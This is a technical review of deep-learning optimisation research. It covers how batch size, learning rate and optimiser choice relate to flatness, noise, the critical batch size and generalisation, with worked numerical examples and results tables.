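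Adaptive sharpness did track the learning rate on CIFAR-10, with higher rates giving flatter solutions. A high learning rate often helps a network that starts from random weights. When training starts from a well-trained model, however, a high rate can destroy features that would have been useful on unfamiliar images, and the flatter solutions then do worse.

These experiments count against flatness as a general explanation of test accuracy, but they did not compare large batches with small ones. Researchers making that comparison normally keep the network, the data and the augmentation fixed. These were also fixed within each group of ResNets, where flatness correlated strongly with test accuracy.

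A different measure might do better. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a "soft rank" of the Hessian, which depends on how many directions have substantial curvature, not on the largest curvature. They show that it gives the expected difference between test and training loss for large data sets if the network's probabilities are well calibrated and certain other conditions hold. It is less reliable for overconfident networks. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between another measure and generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues doubt that any one definition of sharpness can work for every problem. In a simple model they studied, the suitable kind of adaptive sharpness depended on whether few or many inputs mattered.

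### Where batch size breaks the link

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, compared batch sizes of 100 and 5,000 by training VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at a range of constant learning rates. They ran each setting with five random seeds and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, computed on part of the training set.

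With batches of 100, raising the learning rate lowered the sharpness and improved test accuracy, as one would expect if flatness helps. With batches of 5,000, raising the learning rate also lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to the stability limit 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain point. The benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually as the batches grew, in runs with intermediate batch sizes and with the full training set of 50,000.

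Some large-batch and small-batch networks had similar sharpness, but the small-batch ones still had much better test accuracy. The largest eigenvalue therefore cannot be the only thing that matters. This result also counts against the idea that flatness helps only past some threshold that the large-batch networks never reached.

Two other changes also separated sharpness from accuracy:

- Kaur and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with dropout. Switching off up to 20% of the units helped slightly. Switching off 70% gave flatter solutions than 10% did, but worse test accuracy.
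- Adding batch normalisation to VGG-11 hardly changed the sharpness at most learning rates. It lowered test accuracy at low learning rates and raised it at high ones.

With batch normalisation, high learning rates improved test accuracy even for batches of 5,000, so the breakdown at large batch sizes depends on the network. Kaur and colleagues also point out that their results apply only to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and may not hold for other measures of flatness, such as the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues).

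The link between flatness and better test accuracy can reverse. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper solutions, and that these can generalise better. In artificial two-class problems, a tighter decision boundary increased sharpness even when the network classified all new examples correctly. They conclude that sharpness depends partly on the function the network has to learn.

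### When stable solutions must generalise

For some simple networks, flatness is provably enough for good generalisation. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) shows that if SGD with a batch size of 1 is stable at a solution that fits the training data exactly, the trace of the Hessian there is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Stability under gradient descent only requires the largest eigenvalue to stay below 2/η.

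The limit on the Hessian's trace can be n times as large for gradient descent as for SGD on single examples, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose the gradients of the network's output on the n examples are at right angles to each other and each has squared length s. With squared error, the Hessian has n eigenvalues of size s/n, so its trace is s. An SGD step on one example multiplies the displacement along that example's gradient by 1 − ηs, so SGD is stable only if s ≤ 2/η. A gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − ηs/n, so the limit is s ≤ 2n/η. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the limits on the trace are 20 for SGD and 20,000 for gradient descent. For batches of B independent draws, with B much smaller than n, the limit in this example is about 2B/η.

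Wu and Su then connect the trace to the complexity of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Let wⱼ be the incoming weights of unit j, aⱼ its outgoing weight and d the number of inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and there are enough examples, the trace is proportional, up to constant factors, to

Σ (|wⱼ|² + d aⱼ²) ≥ 2√d Σ |aⱼ||wⱼ|

The sum on the right is the path norm, a standard measure of how complicated a function the network can compute. Multiplying wⱼ by 10 and dividing aⱼ by 10 changes the left side but not the right. Rescaling can therefore make a simple network look sharp but cannot make a complicated one look flat, which is how the proof avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues.

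A stable solution therefore has a small path norm, however many units the network has. Up to constants and logarithms, its loss on new data is at most 1/(η²n) for SGD and d/(η²n) for gradient descent. The two bounds are equal if gradient descent uses a learning rate √d times as high, which Wu and Su consider the fairer comparison. In an experiment with 100 inputs and 300 examples, SGD still did better with the learning rates set this way, so the theorem does not fully explain its advantage.

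The contrast is clearer for diagonal linear networks, whose output is Σ aⱼbⱼxⱼ. The trace is roughly Σ (aⱼ² + bⱼ²), which is at least twice the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients aⱼbⱼ. With η = 0.1, stability under SGD keeps this sum below about 10. Stability under gradient descent limits only the largest aⱼ² + bⱼ², so each coefficient could be as large as 10 and the sum over 1,000 inputs could reach 10,000. Wu and Su tested these networks with 300 examples and 1,000 inputs, of which only three mattered. Raising the learning rate reduced the test error of SGD considerably but hardly changed that of gradient descent.

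These results apply to exact fits with noiseless data, and mostly to a batch size of 1. The guarantee may also be weak when the input has many dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) finds that high learning rates can push hidden units into responding to only a few training examples each. Such a unit adds little to the average curvature even if its weights are large, so the network can be flat and still fit its examples one by one.

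### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

The other explanation is based on the strength of the noise. Jastrzębski and colleagues treat SGD as a continuous random motion in which each step lasts a time η. In that time the gradient moves the weights by η∇L, and the noise adds a displacement with covariance η²C/B. The covariance per unit of time is therefore (η/B)C. Two runs with the same η/B follow the same random motion, so their learning curves should match when plotted against epochs.

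To relate this ratio to flatness, they assume that the covariance C equals the Hessian H. The noise floor is then η tr(H)/(4B). The earlier formula for a single parabola gives the same result when summed over all directions, provided ηh is small. At a given excess loss, a ratio 31.25 times as high corresponds to a trace 1/31.25 as large. This relates noise, loss and curvature only once the weights have settled, and does not show that noise leads training to flat solutions.

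They tested the role of the ratio in several ways:

- VGG-11 learned CIFAR-10 at nearly the same pace with η = 0.001 and B = 128 as with η = 0.005 and B = 640.
- A four-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, with batches of 25 to 1,000, had lower sharpness and better validation accuracy at higher ratios. Different combinations with the same ratio had similar accuracy.
- On MNIST with a quarter or half of the labels replaced at random, networks that had memorised the whole training set did better on correctly labelled digits if they had trained at a higher ratio.

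The match broke down when Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied η and B by too large a factor, and it did so sooner on a smaller training set. More noise is not always better. They cite concurrent work by Smith and Le (2017), who derived an optimal noise level from a trade-off between the depth and the width of a minimum. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, report that the relation to curvature may not hold beyond the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered.

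Noise and flatness rose together in most of these experiments, so the results don't show which of the two improved test accuracy. Kaur and colleagues separated them by training VGG-11 with batches of 100, 200 and 500 and learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 respectively, which kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) constant. Test accuracy was similar, but sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, was lowest for the largest batches because their learning rate was highest. The researchers found the same in a 32-layer residual network. In this range of batch sizes, test accuracy depended on η/B and not on sharpness.

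In the 2017 experiment, the learning rate stayed the same when the batch size fell, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) rose 31.25-fold. If the first part of the run had less noise than was best, we would expect better test accuracy after the switch, based on these results.

### A penalty hidden in the steps

The ratio η/B may matter for a reason other than random motion. SGD takes steps of finite length, and this shifts its average path as well as making it noisy. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out the shift for gradient descent. Compare a step of gradient descent with a smooth slide downhill for a time η:

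one step: w − η∇L

smooth slide: w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + …

The slide ends at a different point because the gradient changes on the way. To make a smooth slide end where the step does, one has to change the loss. Since H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|², the right change is

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

On the parabola ½hw² with ηh = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.9. Following the gradient continuously for the same time multiplies w by 0.9048 on the original loss, and by 0.9003 on the loss with an added penalty on large gradients. Gradient descent thus behaves as if the loss included that penalty.

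Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this to SGD that uses every example once per epoch. With m batches, each step changes the gradients of the batches that follow. Averaged over all possible orders, every batch affects every other batch equally, but no batch affects itself. These missing terms produce a penalty on the gradient of each batch, and the average path follows

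L + (η/4m) Σ |ĝₖ|²

where ĝₖ is the gradient of batch k. This is the penalty that Geiping and colleagues later added to full-batch training. Averaged over the ways of dividing n examples into batches of B, it becomes

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) · (n − B)/(n − 1) · tr(C)

The batch size appears only in the last term, which penalises differences between the gradients of single examples. With 50,000 examples, going from B = 1,000 to B = 32 makes this term about 32 times as strong and leaves the other penalty unchanged. This term is zero for the full batch. When B is small, it dominates, so the penalty depends on η/B, as the random motion does.

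Smith and colleagues tested the penalty by training a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. They then trained at an eighth of that rate and added the penalty to the loss, with an adjustable number λ in place of η. Test accuracy improved markedly, and the best λ was also 2⁻⁶. When they varied the batch size B, accuracy stayed about the same as long as λ/B stayed the same.

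They also separated the effect of the penalty from that of the random motion. Instead of one step of size η on each batch, they took n steps of size η/n on the same batch. To a first approximation, this keeps the random motion of the weights equally strong but divides the penalty by n. On a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs with B = 32, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16, despite 16 times as many updates. If only the strength of the random motion mattered, the two networks should have been equally accurate.

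The derivation requires the learning rate times the number of steps per epoch to be small, but at the best learning rate in the first experiment this product was about 24. The derivation also does not cover training near the stability limit, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether the swings there contribute to generalisation. The penalty is zero wherever the network fits every example exactly, so it can influence which exact fit training reaches, but once training reaches one, the penalty does not push it towards another.

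The penalty also depends on flatness. If C is close to H, the last term is close to η tr(H)/(4B), so the noise favours flatter solutions, with flatness measured by the trace of H rather than its largest eigenvalue.

### Changing one thing directly

Most of the evidence for flatness is correlational. Foret and colleagues' sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) provides a more direct test because it is designed to lower sharpness. Its objective is to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. In practice, SAM takes a trial step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

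Kaur and colleagues trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation in this way, with values of ρ up to 0.1 and two learning rates. Raising ρ lowered the largest eigenvalue at both batch sizes. Test accuracy rose with batches of 100, but did not improve and sometimes fell with batches of 5,000. The residual network without batch normalisation showed the same pattern with batches of 100 and 1,000. On VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SAM helped at both batch sizes, but each setting was run only once.

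If a low largest eigenvalue were enough to improve generalisation, SAM should have helped the large-batch networks too. It may have failed to because its trial step uses the gradient ĝ of the current batch. To a first approximation, SAM adds ρ|ĝ| to the loss, and |ĝ|² is on average |∇L|² + tr(C)/B. The term tr(C)/B is 50 times as large with batches of 100 as with batches of 5,000. SAM would then strengthen much the same penalty that small-batch SGD already has, but only when the batches are small. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention earlier work that also found it important for SAM to measure sharpness on small groups of examples.

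SAM does not always produce flatter solutions. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that it, like some other methods, often led to sharper ones in their large experiments.

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested the gradient penalty itself. They trained ResNet-18 with batches of 5,120, divided each batch into blocks of 128, and penalised the squared length of each block's gradient. A second version of the penalty computes these gradients with labels drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. They call it the Fisher penalty. A third penalises the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights, whatever the errors are. They tuned the learning rate and the strength of the penalty separately in each case. The table gives test accuracy, with the better of two versions of the sensitivity penalty:

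| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 128 | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Batch 5,120 | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| + gradient penalty | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| + Fisher penalty | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| + sensitivity penalty | 90.46% | 66.41% | 26.07% | 92.08% |

The gradient penalty closed most of the gap on all four data sets, and the Fisher penalty closed it completely on three. With blocks of 2,560 examples, the gradient penalty lost its benefit on CIFAR-100 and most of it on Tiny-ImageNet, as expected if disagreement between small groups of examples is what matters. The Fisher penalty also failed on CIFAR-100 with the larger blocks, but it reached 37.71% test accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

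The success of the Fisher penalty can also be evidence for flatness. When the labels are drawn from the network's own probabilities, the average squared gradient of an example has the same factor, p(1 − p), as its curvature. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the trace of the first sum in the Gauss-Newton decomposition, and that sum makes up most of the Hessian late in training. Penalising the sum of the curvatures recovered the small-batch accuracy, whereas SAM lowered the largest curvature of large-batch networks without improving their accuracy. This suggests that the sum matters more than the maximum, but the two experiments used different networks, and only Novack's had batch normalisation.

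Novack and colleagues also tried a method without a penalty, taking steps in the direction of the large-batch gradient but with the length of a small block's gradient. This nearly matched small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 92.16%, but reached only 68.4% on CIFAR-100, where small batches reached 71.21%. The average length of the block gradients changed differently during these runs than in small-batch training, so a network can come close to small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-10 without reproducing that pattern. Adding artificial noise to the large-batch steps worked less well on CIFAR-100. The best of six settings reached 67.54%, although earlier work had found that this kind of noise beat small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10.

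One can also push a network away from flat solutions to see whether it does worse. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes such an experiment by Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. They used relative flatness, a measure that does not change when the layers are rescaled. Networks that they discouraged from becoming flat took much longer to generalise. This is better evidence that flatness plays a causal role than a correlation would be, but it concerns how soon a network generalises, not its final accuracy.

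## Raising the batch size or replacing the optimiser mid-run

Sagun and colleagues switched from large batches to small ones, but developers usually do the reverse, because large batches keep more processors busy and their weaker noise gives a lower loss towards the end of training. Developers therefore need to know whether a network that starts with small batches still generalises better after the switch.

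Keskar and colleagues continued small-batch runs with large batches. Only the later of these 100 "warm starts" improved test accuracy, which suggests that the switch has to come late enough. They therefore proposed raising the batch size gradually during training. They also tracked sharpness as the loss fell. Near the start of training it was about the same for both batch sizes. Later it rose rapidly in the large-batch run, while in the small-batch run it stayed roughly constant and then fell.

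After 90 small-batch epochs, a run already has most of the accuracy that small batches will give it, so the large batches that follow only have to preserve it. They did preserve it, though this was not guaranteed. In later work by He and colleagues, continuing from averaged weights at a small learning rate could lower test accuracy by four points.

*Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) turned this kind of switch into a practical schedule. Developers of image networks usually start with a high learning rate η and cut it several times. Multiplying the batch size B by 5 reduces the noise ratio η/B as much as dividing η by 5, but needs fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 391 steps at a batch size of 128 and 79 at 640. The two schedules usually gave the same learning curves on training and test data, with plain SGD, momentum and Adam. A ResNet-50 trained this way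 reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet in under 30 minutes.

Raising the batch size by a factor of 5 gives the same noise as cutting the learning rate η by that factor, but a different stability limit. The cut raises the limit on sharpness for full-gradient descent, 2/η, by a factor of 5, while the larger batch leaves it unchanged. The network trained with growing batches must therefore stay in flatter regions of the loss.

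In *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018), Lin, Stich and colleagues switched methods mid-run in a way closer to the 2017 experiment. At first, the processors combine their gradients at every step, which amounts to using one large batch. Later, each processor takes several small-batch steps on its own copy of the weights before the copies are averaged. This "post-local SGD" gave better test accuracy than using large batches for the whole run, and was equally efficient.

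On a parabola, the average of the copies would follow the same path as large-batch training, because their noise averages out, so any benefit must come from changes in curvature. In the valley ½(1 + x²)y² used earlier, each copy swings more widely in y than a large-batch run would, which pushes x more strongly towards the flat part. Averaging then cancels most of the swings. The method could combine the low noise floor of large batches with the tendency of small batches to move towards flat regions.

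### Training on each text once

All these experiments used image or speech data that the networks saw many times. When a language model sees each text only once, the gap cannot come from overfitting, because each batch gradient is on average the gradient of the loss on new text. When the data repeat, the gradient moves the network towards fitting the particular training examples, and noise can affect which fit it reaches.

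In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023), Vyas and colleagues compared training on repeated data with training in a single pass, using image and language data. Small-batch noise could improve the result when data was repeated, but they found no such benefit in a single pass, where the only advantage of small batches was that each step required less computation. They describe single-pass SGD as taking noisy steps along a "golden path", which gradient descent without noise would follow.

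For these models, training with large batches can therefore do worse than training with small ones on the same amount of text, because it takes fewer steps, but it should not do worse over the same number of steps. The practical problem is how large a batch can be before training needs more text to reach the same loss.

### The critical batch size

Suppose that the full gradient at the current weights is G, the Hessian is H and the covariance of the single-example gradients is C. In the quadratic approximation, one step of SGD changes the loss on average by

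−η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HC)/B)

As in the calculation of batch sharpness, the second term is the cost of curvature, and gradient noise increases it. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the loss falls by

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HC) / (GᵀHG)

Here ΔL_max is the fall in loss with the full gradient. B_noise is the batch size at which a step achieves half of it:

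| Batch size | Progress per step, share of maximum | Progress per example, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| B_noise/10 | 91%/10, or about 9% | 91% |
| B_noise | 50% | 50% |
| 10 B_noise | 91% | 9% |

Doubling a batch that is far below B_noise nearly doubles the progress per step, and so wastes little text. If the batch is already far above B_noise, the extra examples hardly help.

The formula comes from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), who used it to estimate the critical batch size, the largest batch size that reaches about as low a loss as smaller batches after the same amount of text, provided the learning rate is adjusted. Because computing H takes a lot of compute, they replaced B_noise with the simpler ratio tr(C)/|G|², called the gradient noise scale. The two are equal if the curvature is the same in every direction.

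Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that curvature is not equal in all directions and that developers train language models with Adam, not SGD. They measured the critical batch size directly, using checkpoints of the OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion weights. From each checkpoint they started several short runs of 2 billion tokens. If a run used k times the original batch size, they multiplied the learning rate by √k, a common rule for Adam. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose final loss was at most 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

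The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. The gradient noise scale was too low an estimate of the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same pattern over time.

A batch size that suits most of the run can therefore be far too large at the start. In *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3 billion weights took 47 minutes to reach a loss of 6.2 with a fixed batch of 2,048 sequences. It took under 2 minutes with the paper's system, which started with 16 sequences and raised the batch size during training. A loss of 6.2 is still very high, so this difference concerns only the beginning of training.

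### Batch-size warm-up

Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to plan a run in which the batch size grows with the critical batch size. They trained the 1-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 sequences per batch. They doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, multiplying the learning rate by √2 each time. For comparison, they trained one model with 1,024 sequences throughout and another with 4,096. All three then trained on 50 billion more tokens while the learning rate fell to zero.

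| Batch size | Loss before learning-rate decay | Loss after decay | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | About 157,000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | About 89,000 |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | About 39,000 |

The warm-up run took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower loss. When the learning rate fell to zero, its lead in loss shrank from 0.017 to 0.005, and the constant large-batch run dropped from second place to last. A noise floor would explain both changes. The small-batch run had the most noise before the decay, which hid part of its progress, and the decay removed most of the noise from every run.

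Results on other measures were mixed. The small-batch model had the lowest loss on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tasks, both before and after the decay. After the decay, it did slightly better on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, but slightly worse on C4, a collection of web pages. The differences are small, and Merrill and colleagues report only one run for each schedule. The experiment is stronger evidence that warm-up saves many steps with little or no harm to the model than that it improves the model.

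### Fast catch-up

*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* found that a run that switches to large batches late soon catches up with one that used them from the start. After the switch, its loss dropped quickly and then roughly matched the other run's at the same number of steps, although it had processed much less text.

The explanation starts from a model of linear regression trained by SGD at a constant learning rate. Let time t be the number of steps multiplied by η, and let b(τ) be the batch size at time τ. Up to constant factors, the loss above its minimum is

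t⁻ˢ + ησ² ∫ K(t − τ)/b(τ) dτ, where K(u) = (u + 1)⁻⁽¹⁺ᵖ⁾

and the integral runs from 0 to t. The first term is the part of the task that the model has still to learn. It does not depend on the batch size, and it falls slowly if s is small, which is the case for a hard task. The second term adds up the effects of past gradient noise, with σ² the strength of the noise in the data. K describes how quickly the model forgets the noise, and p, a number between 0 and 1, depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over the directions. With a constant batch size, the formula reduces to

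t⁻ˢ + ησ²/B

Two runs with different batch sizes but the same number of steps therefore differ only in the second term, the noise floor. After a switch at time t₀, the difference shrinks roughly as δ⁻ᵖ, where δ is the time since the switch.

For example, take s = 0.4, p = 0.5 and a switch at t₀ = 10,000. By time 10,100, about 91% of the difference has disappeared, while the first term has fallen by only 0.4%. By time 11,000, the figures are 98% and 3.7%. When s is smaller than p, the effect of the old noise fades long before training makes much more progress on the task.

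The same formula describes the jump after a cut in batch size, when the noise term rises as quickly as it falls after an increase. But the formula does not produce the later fall in loss that Sagun and colleagues saw, because the curvature in linear regression never changes.

Fast catch-up makes it possible to postpone the large batches. The main test used a language model with 1 billion weights, of which about 209 million were active for any one token. This is a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The model trained on about 400 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. In one set of runs, the batch size rose from 640 to 1,280 sequences at different points. The later the switch, the more steps the same text provides:

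| Switch from 640 to 1,280 | Steps for 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| From the start | 38,000 |
| After 50 billion tokens | 43,000 |
| After 200 billion | 57,000 |
| After 300 billion | 67,000 |
| Never | 76,000 |

Without a switch to a larger batch, the model takes the most steps but ends at the highest noise floor. A late switch keeps most of those steps and still lowers the noise before the end. In the experiments, late switches gave a lower validation loss than early ones or a constant batch size. The same was true of a model with 1.1 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. In another run of that model, the batch size rose to 1,280, then 1,920, then 2,560, and after each rise the loss joined the curve for the new batch size.

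In a smaller experiment, with a model of 200 million weights and 4 billion tokens, the best time to switch was after about 70% of the text. The theory predicts that for hard tasks, the large-batch part should take up a smaller share of the run as the amount of text grows. Runs of a 50-million-weight model on 1.3 to 5 billion tokens closely followed the predicted power law. Under the theory, easy tasks should use large batches from the start.

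These results do not contradict those of Merrill and colleagues, who aimed to save steps without raising the loss. Late switching is meant to reach the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text, though it takes more steps. The theory assumes SGD, whereas the language models were trained with AdamW. It also assumes a constant learning rate, which is not the usual practice in language-model training. In further runs with a falling learning rate, the loss still caught up, but more slowly near the end. The formula accounts for this because time t increases more slowly when η is small.

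### The optimiser's stored averages

The SGD that Sagun and colleagues used has no memory of earlier steps. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ĝ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²

w ← w − ηm/√v

This leaves out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. After a change of batch size, m and v still reflect the old batches. Merrill and colleagues expected the loss to spike for this reason, and chose their window of 2 billion tokens to give each run time to recover.

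Sakip and colleagues saw such spikes when their system raised the batch size while training models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The loss recovered within a few steps. They explain that the learning rate rises immediately, by the square-root rule, while v still reflects the old scale of the gradients, so the steps are too large to be stable until v adjusts. To limit this instability, the system at most doubles the batch size with each increase.

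A numerical example shows that the old value of v cannot start the instability by itself. Suppose that noise accounts for nearly all of ĝ², as it often does late in training. Doubling the batch size halves the average of ĝ², and the square-root rule multiplies η by 1.41. Sakip and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95, so v approaches its new level as follows:

| Steps after the change | v, relative to before | η/√v, relative to before |
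|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 14 | 0.74 | 1.64 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 1.96 |
| Many | 0.5 | 2 |

Adam multiplies the averaged gradient by η/√v, which rises by 41% at once and then continues to grow. The old value of v is too large, which limits the step size, so the higher learning rate must be what starts the instability.

The delay in v can still make the spike worse, because v rises slowly when the steps overshoot and the gradients grow. If the gradient of one weight suddenly becomes ten times as large, v rises only to 0.95 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 times its old value. Without the averaging in m, the step would be about four times as long as usual. As v continues to rise, the steps become shorter and the loss can recover.

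After a cut in batch size, the old value of v makes the steps too long from the start. If B falls to a quarter and η stays the same, the noisy gradients become twice as large. Without the averaging in m, the first steps would be nearly twice as long as before. They would be 26% too long after 14 steps and 4% too long after 45. If the 2017 experiment were repeated with Adam, the old value of v would therefore be another possible cause of the jump, besides a higher noise floor and a catapult.

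Sakip and colleagues attribute the spikes to the sudden rise in learning rate, but they did not test this by changing one thing at a time. One could double the batch size without changing the learning rate, or raise the learning rate gradually over the next 50 steps. If the spikes disappeared, the sudden rise would be the cause. The main runs of *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* kept the learning rate constant and their loss fell at the switch, which fits this explanation, but those runs used different models and data.

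### From Adam to SGD

Replacing the optimiser changes the direction of the steps as well as their noise. In *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD*, Keskar and Socher (2017) wanted to combine Adam's fast early progress with the better test accuracy that SGD often gives on images. When they trained DenseNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD after 10 epochs gave about the same test accuracy as using SGD throughout. Switching after 80 epochs left a generalisation gap similar to that of Adam alone. In the warm starts, too, the early part of training limited what a later change of method could do.

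Their method chooses both the time of the switch and the learning rate for SGD. At each step, it compares Adam's step p with the gradient g and computes

γ = |p|² / (−pᵀg)

γ is the learning rate at which an SGD step, −γg, would move the weights as far in the direction of Adam's step, p, as Adam does. For example, if g = (2, 1) and p = (−0.1, −0.1), then |p|² = 0.02, −pᵀg = 0.3 and γ = 0.02/0.3 ≈ 0.067. The SGD step would be about (−0.133, −0.067), and its component along p is p. The method keeps a running average of γ. When the average and the current value agree almost exactly, training switches to SGD with that average as the learning rate.

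On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the switch from Adam to SGD usually came within the first 20 epochs and closed most of the gap between the two methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, test accuracy dropped sharply at the switch, then recovered and rose above Adam's best. Adam did better than SGD on recurrent networks trained to predict text, and the switched runs lost performance temporarily before ending at about Adam's level. So a sudden drop followed by recovery can occur without any change in batch size, and it does not always lead to a better network.

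### AdamW and Muon

Interest has since moved to Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Several developers use it for large language models. Muon keeps a running sum M of the gradient matrices. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits M into perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ are their strengths. Muon moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. In practice it approximates UVᵀ with a fast method, and an optimiser such as AdamW handles the weights that do not form such matrices.

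The difference shows in a single step with the gradient matrix

[3 1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its singular values are 4 and 2. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves along [1 1; 1 1], whose singular values are 2 and 0. It has lost one of the two directions. Muon moves along [1 0; 0 1], whose singular values are both 1.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, argue that such differences leave the weights with a structure that suits one optimiser better than the other. They prove this for a simple problem with many exact solutions, using a simplified Muon and a sign-based method in place of Adam. For inputs (3, 1) and a correct output of 1, the sign-based method reaches (0.25, 0.25), the exact solution whose largest entry is smallest. Muon reaches (0.3, 0.1), the exact solution with the shortest length.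 Although both sets of weights already fit exactly, each would have to change to match the solution that the other method reaches.

To see whether this matters in language models, they trained one model with Adam and one with Muon, each with 561 million weights, on about 11 billion tokens. They then trained both further on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using each optimiser. This second stage is called fine-tuning. They searched for the best learning rate in each case and averaged three runs. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, relative to the model before fine-tuning, so lower is better:

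| First optimiser | Fine-tuning optimiser | All weights trained | Low-rank change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Muon | Adam | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| Adam | Adam | 0.710 | 0.721 |
| Adam | Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |

Changing the optimiser raised perplexity by 3.2% for the model first trained with Muon and by 1.3% for the other. It also lowered the best learning rate, which suggests that large changes damaged what the model had already learned.

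The last column shows the effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns only a restricted change to each matrix. Qu and colleagues present it as a remedy because it reduces the penalty for a mismatch. But for the model first trained with Adam, the penalty shrank only because Adam's result got worse, not because Muon's improved. LoRA did help Muon on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights first trained with Adam. After fine-tuning on mathematics, LoRA raised Muon's score on GSM8K, a set of school problems, from 57.4% to about 59.6%, and lowered Adam's from 61.7% to about 59.6%. On common-sense questions, the choice of optimiser made no difference even without LoRA.

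In October 2026, five months after that study, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, reported little or no penalty for switching optimisers. They trained seven models with 1.2 billion weights on 24 billion tokens, each with a different mixture of AdamW and Muon. Each mixture had a fixed probability, between 0 and 1, of using Muon at any step, and used AdamW otherwise. They then fine-tuned each model with each of the seven mixtures on a broad collection of instructions and answers, and scored the results by their average on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

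This design separates the effect of a mismatch from the quality of each optimiser. If Muon is better at fine-tuning, it will score well after AdamW too. Zhao and colleagues therefore predicted each score from the averages for its first and second optimisers, then compared the prediction with the actual score. If matching mattered, the matched pairs should have scored above the prediction. AdamW followed by AdamW scored 0.2 points below it, and Muon followed by Muon scored 0.2 points above. By comparison, the choice of fine-tuning mixture alone moved the average score by up to 1.6 points, in favour of Muon.

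They also continued training on the original kind of text, to rule out an effect of the new data. Matched optimisers did better at one fixed learning rate, but tuning the learning rate for each pair removed the advantage. Poor tuning can therefore make switching look harmful, but this does not explain the earlier result, because Qu and colleagues also tuned their learning rates.

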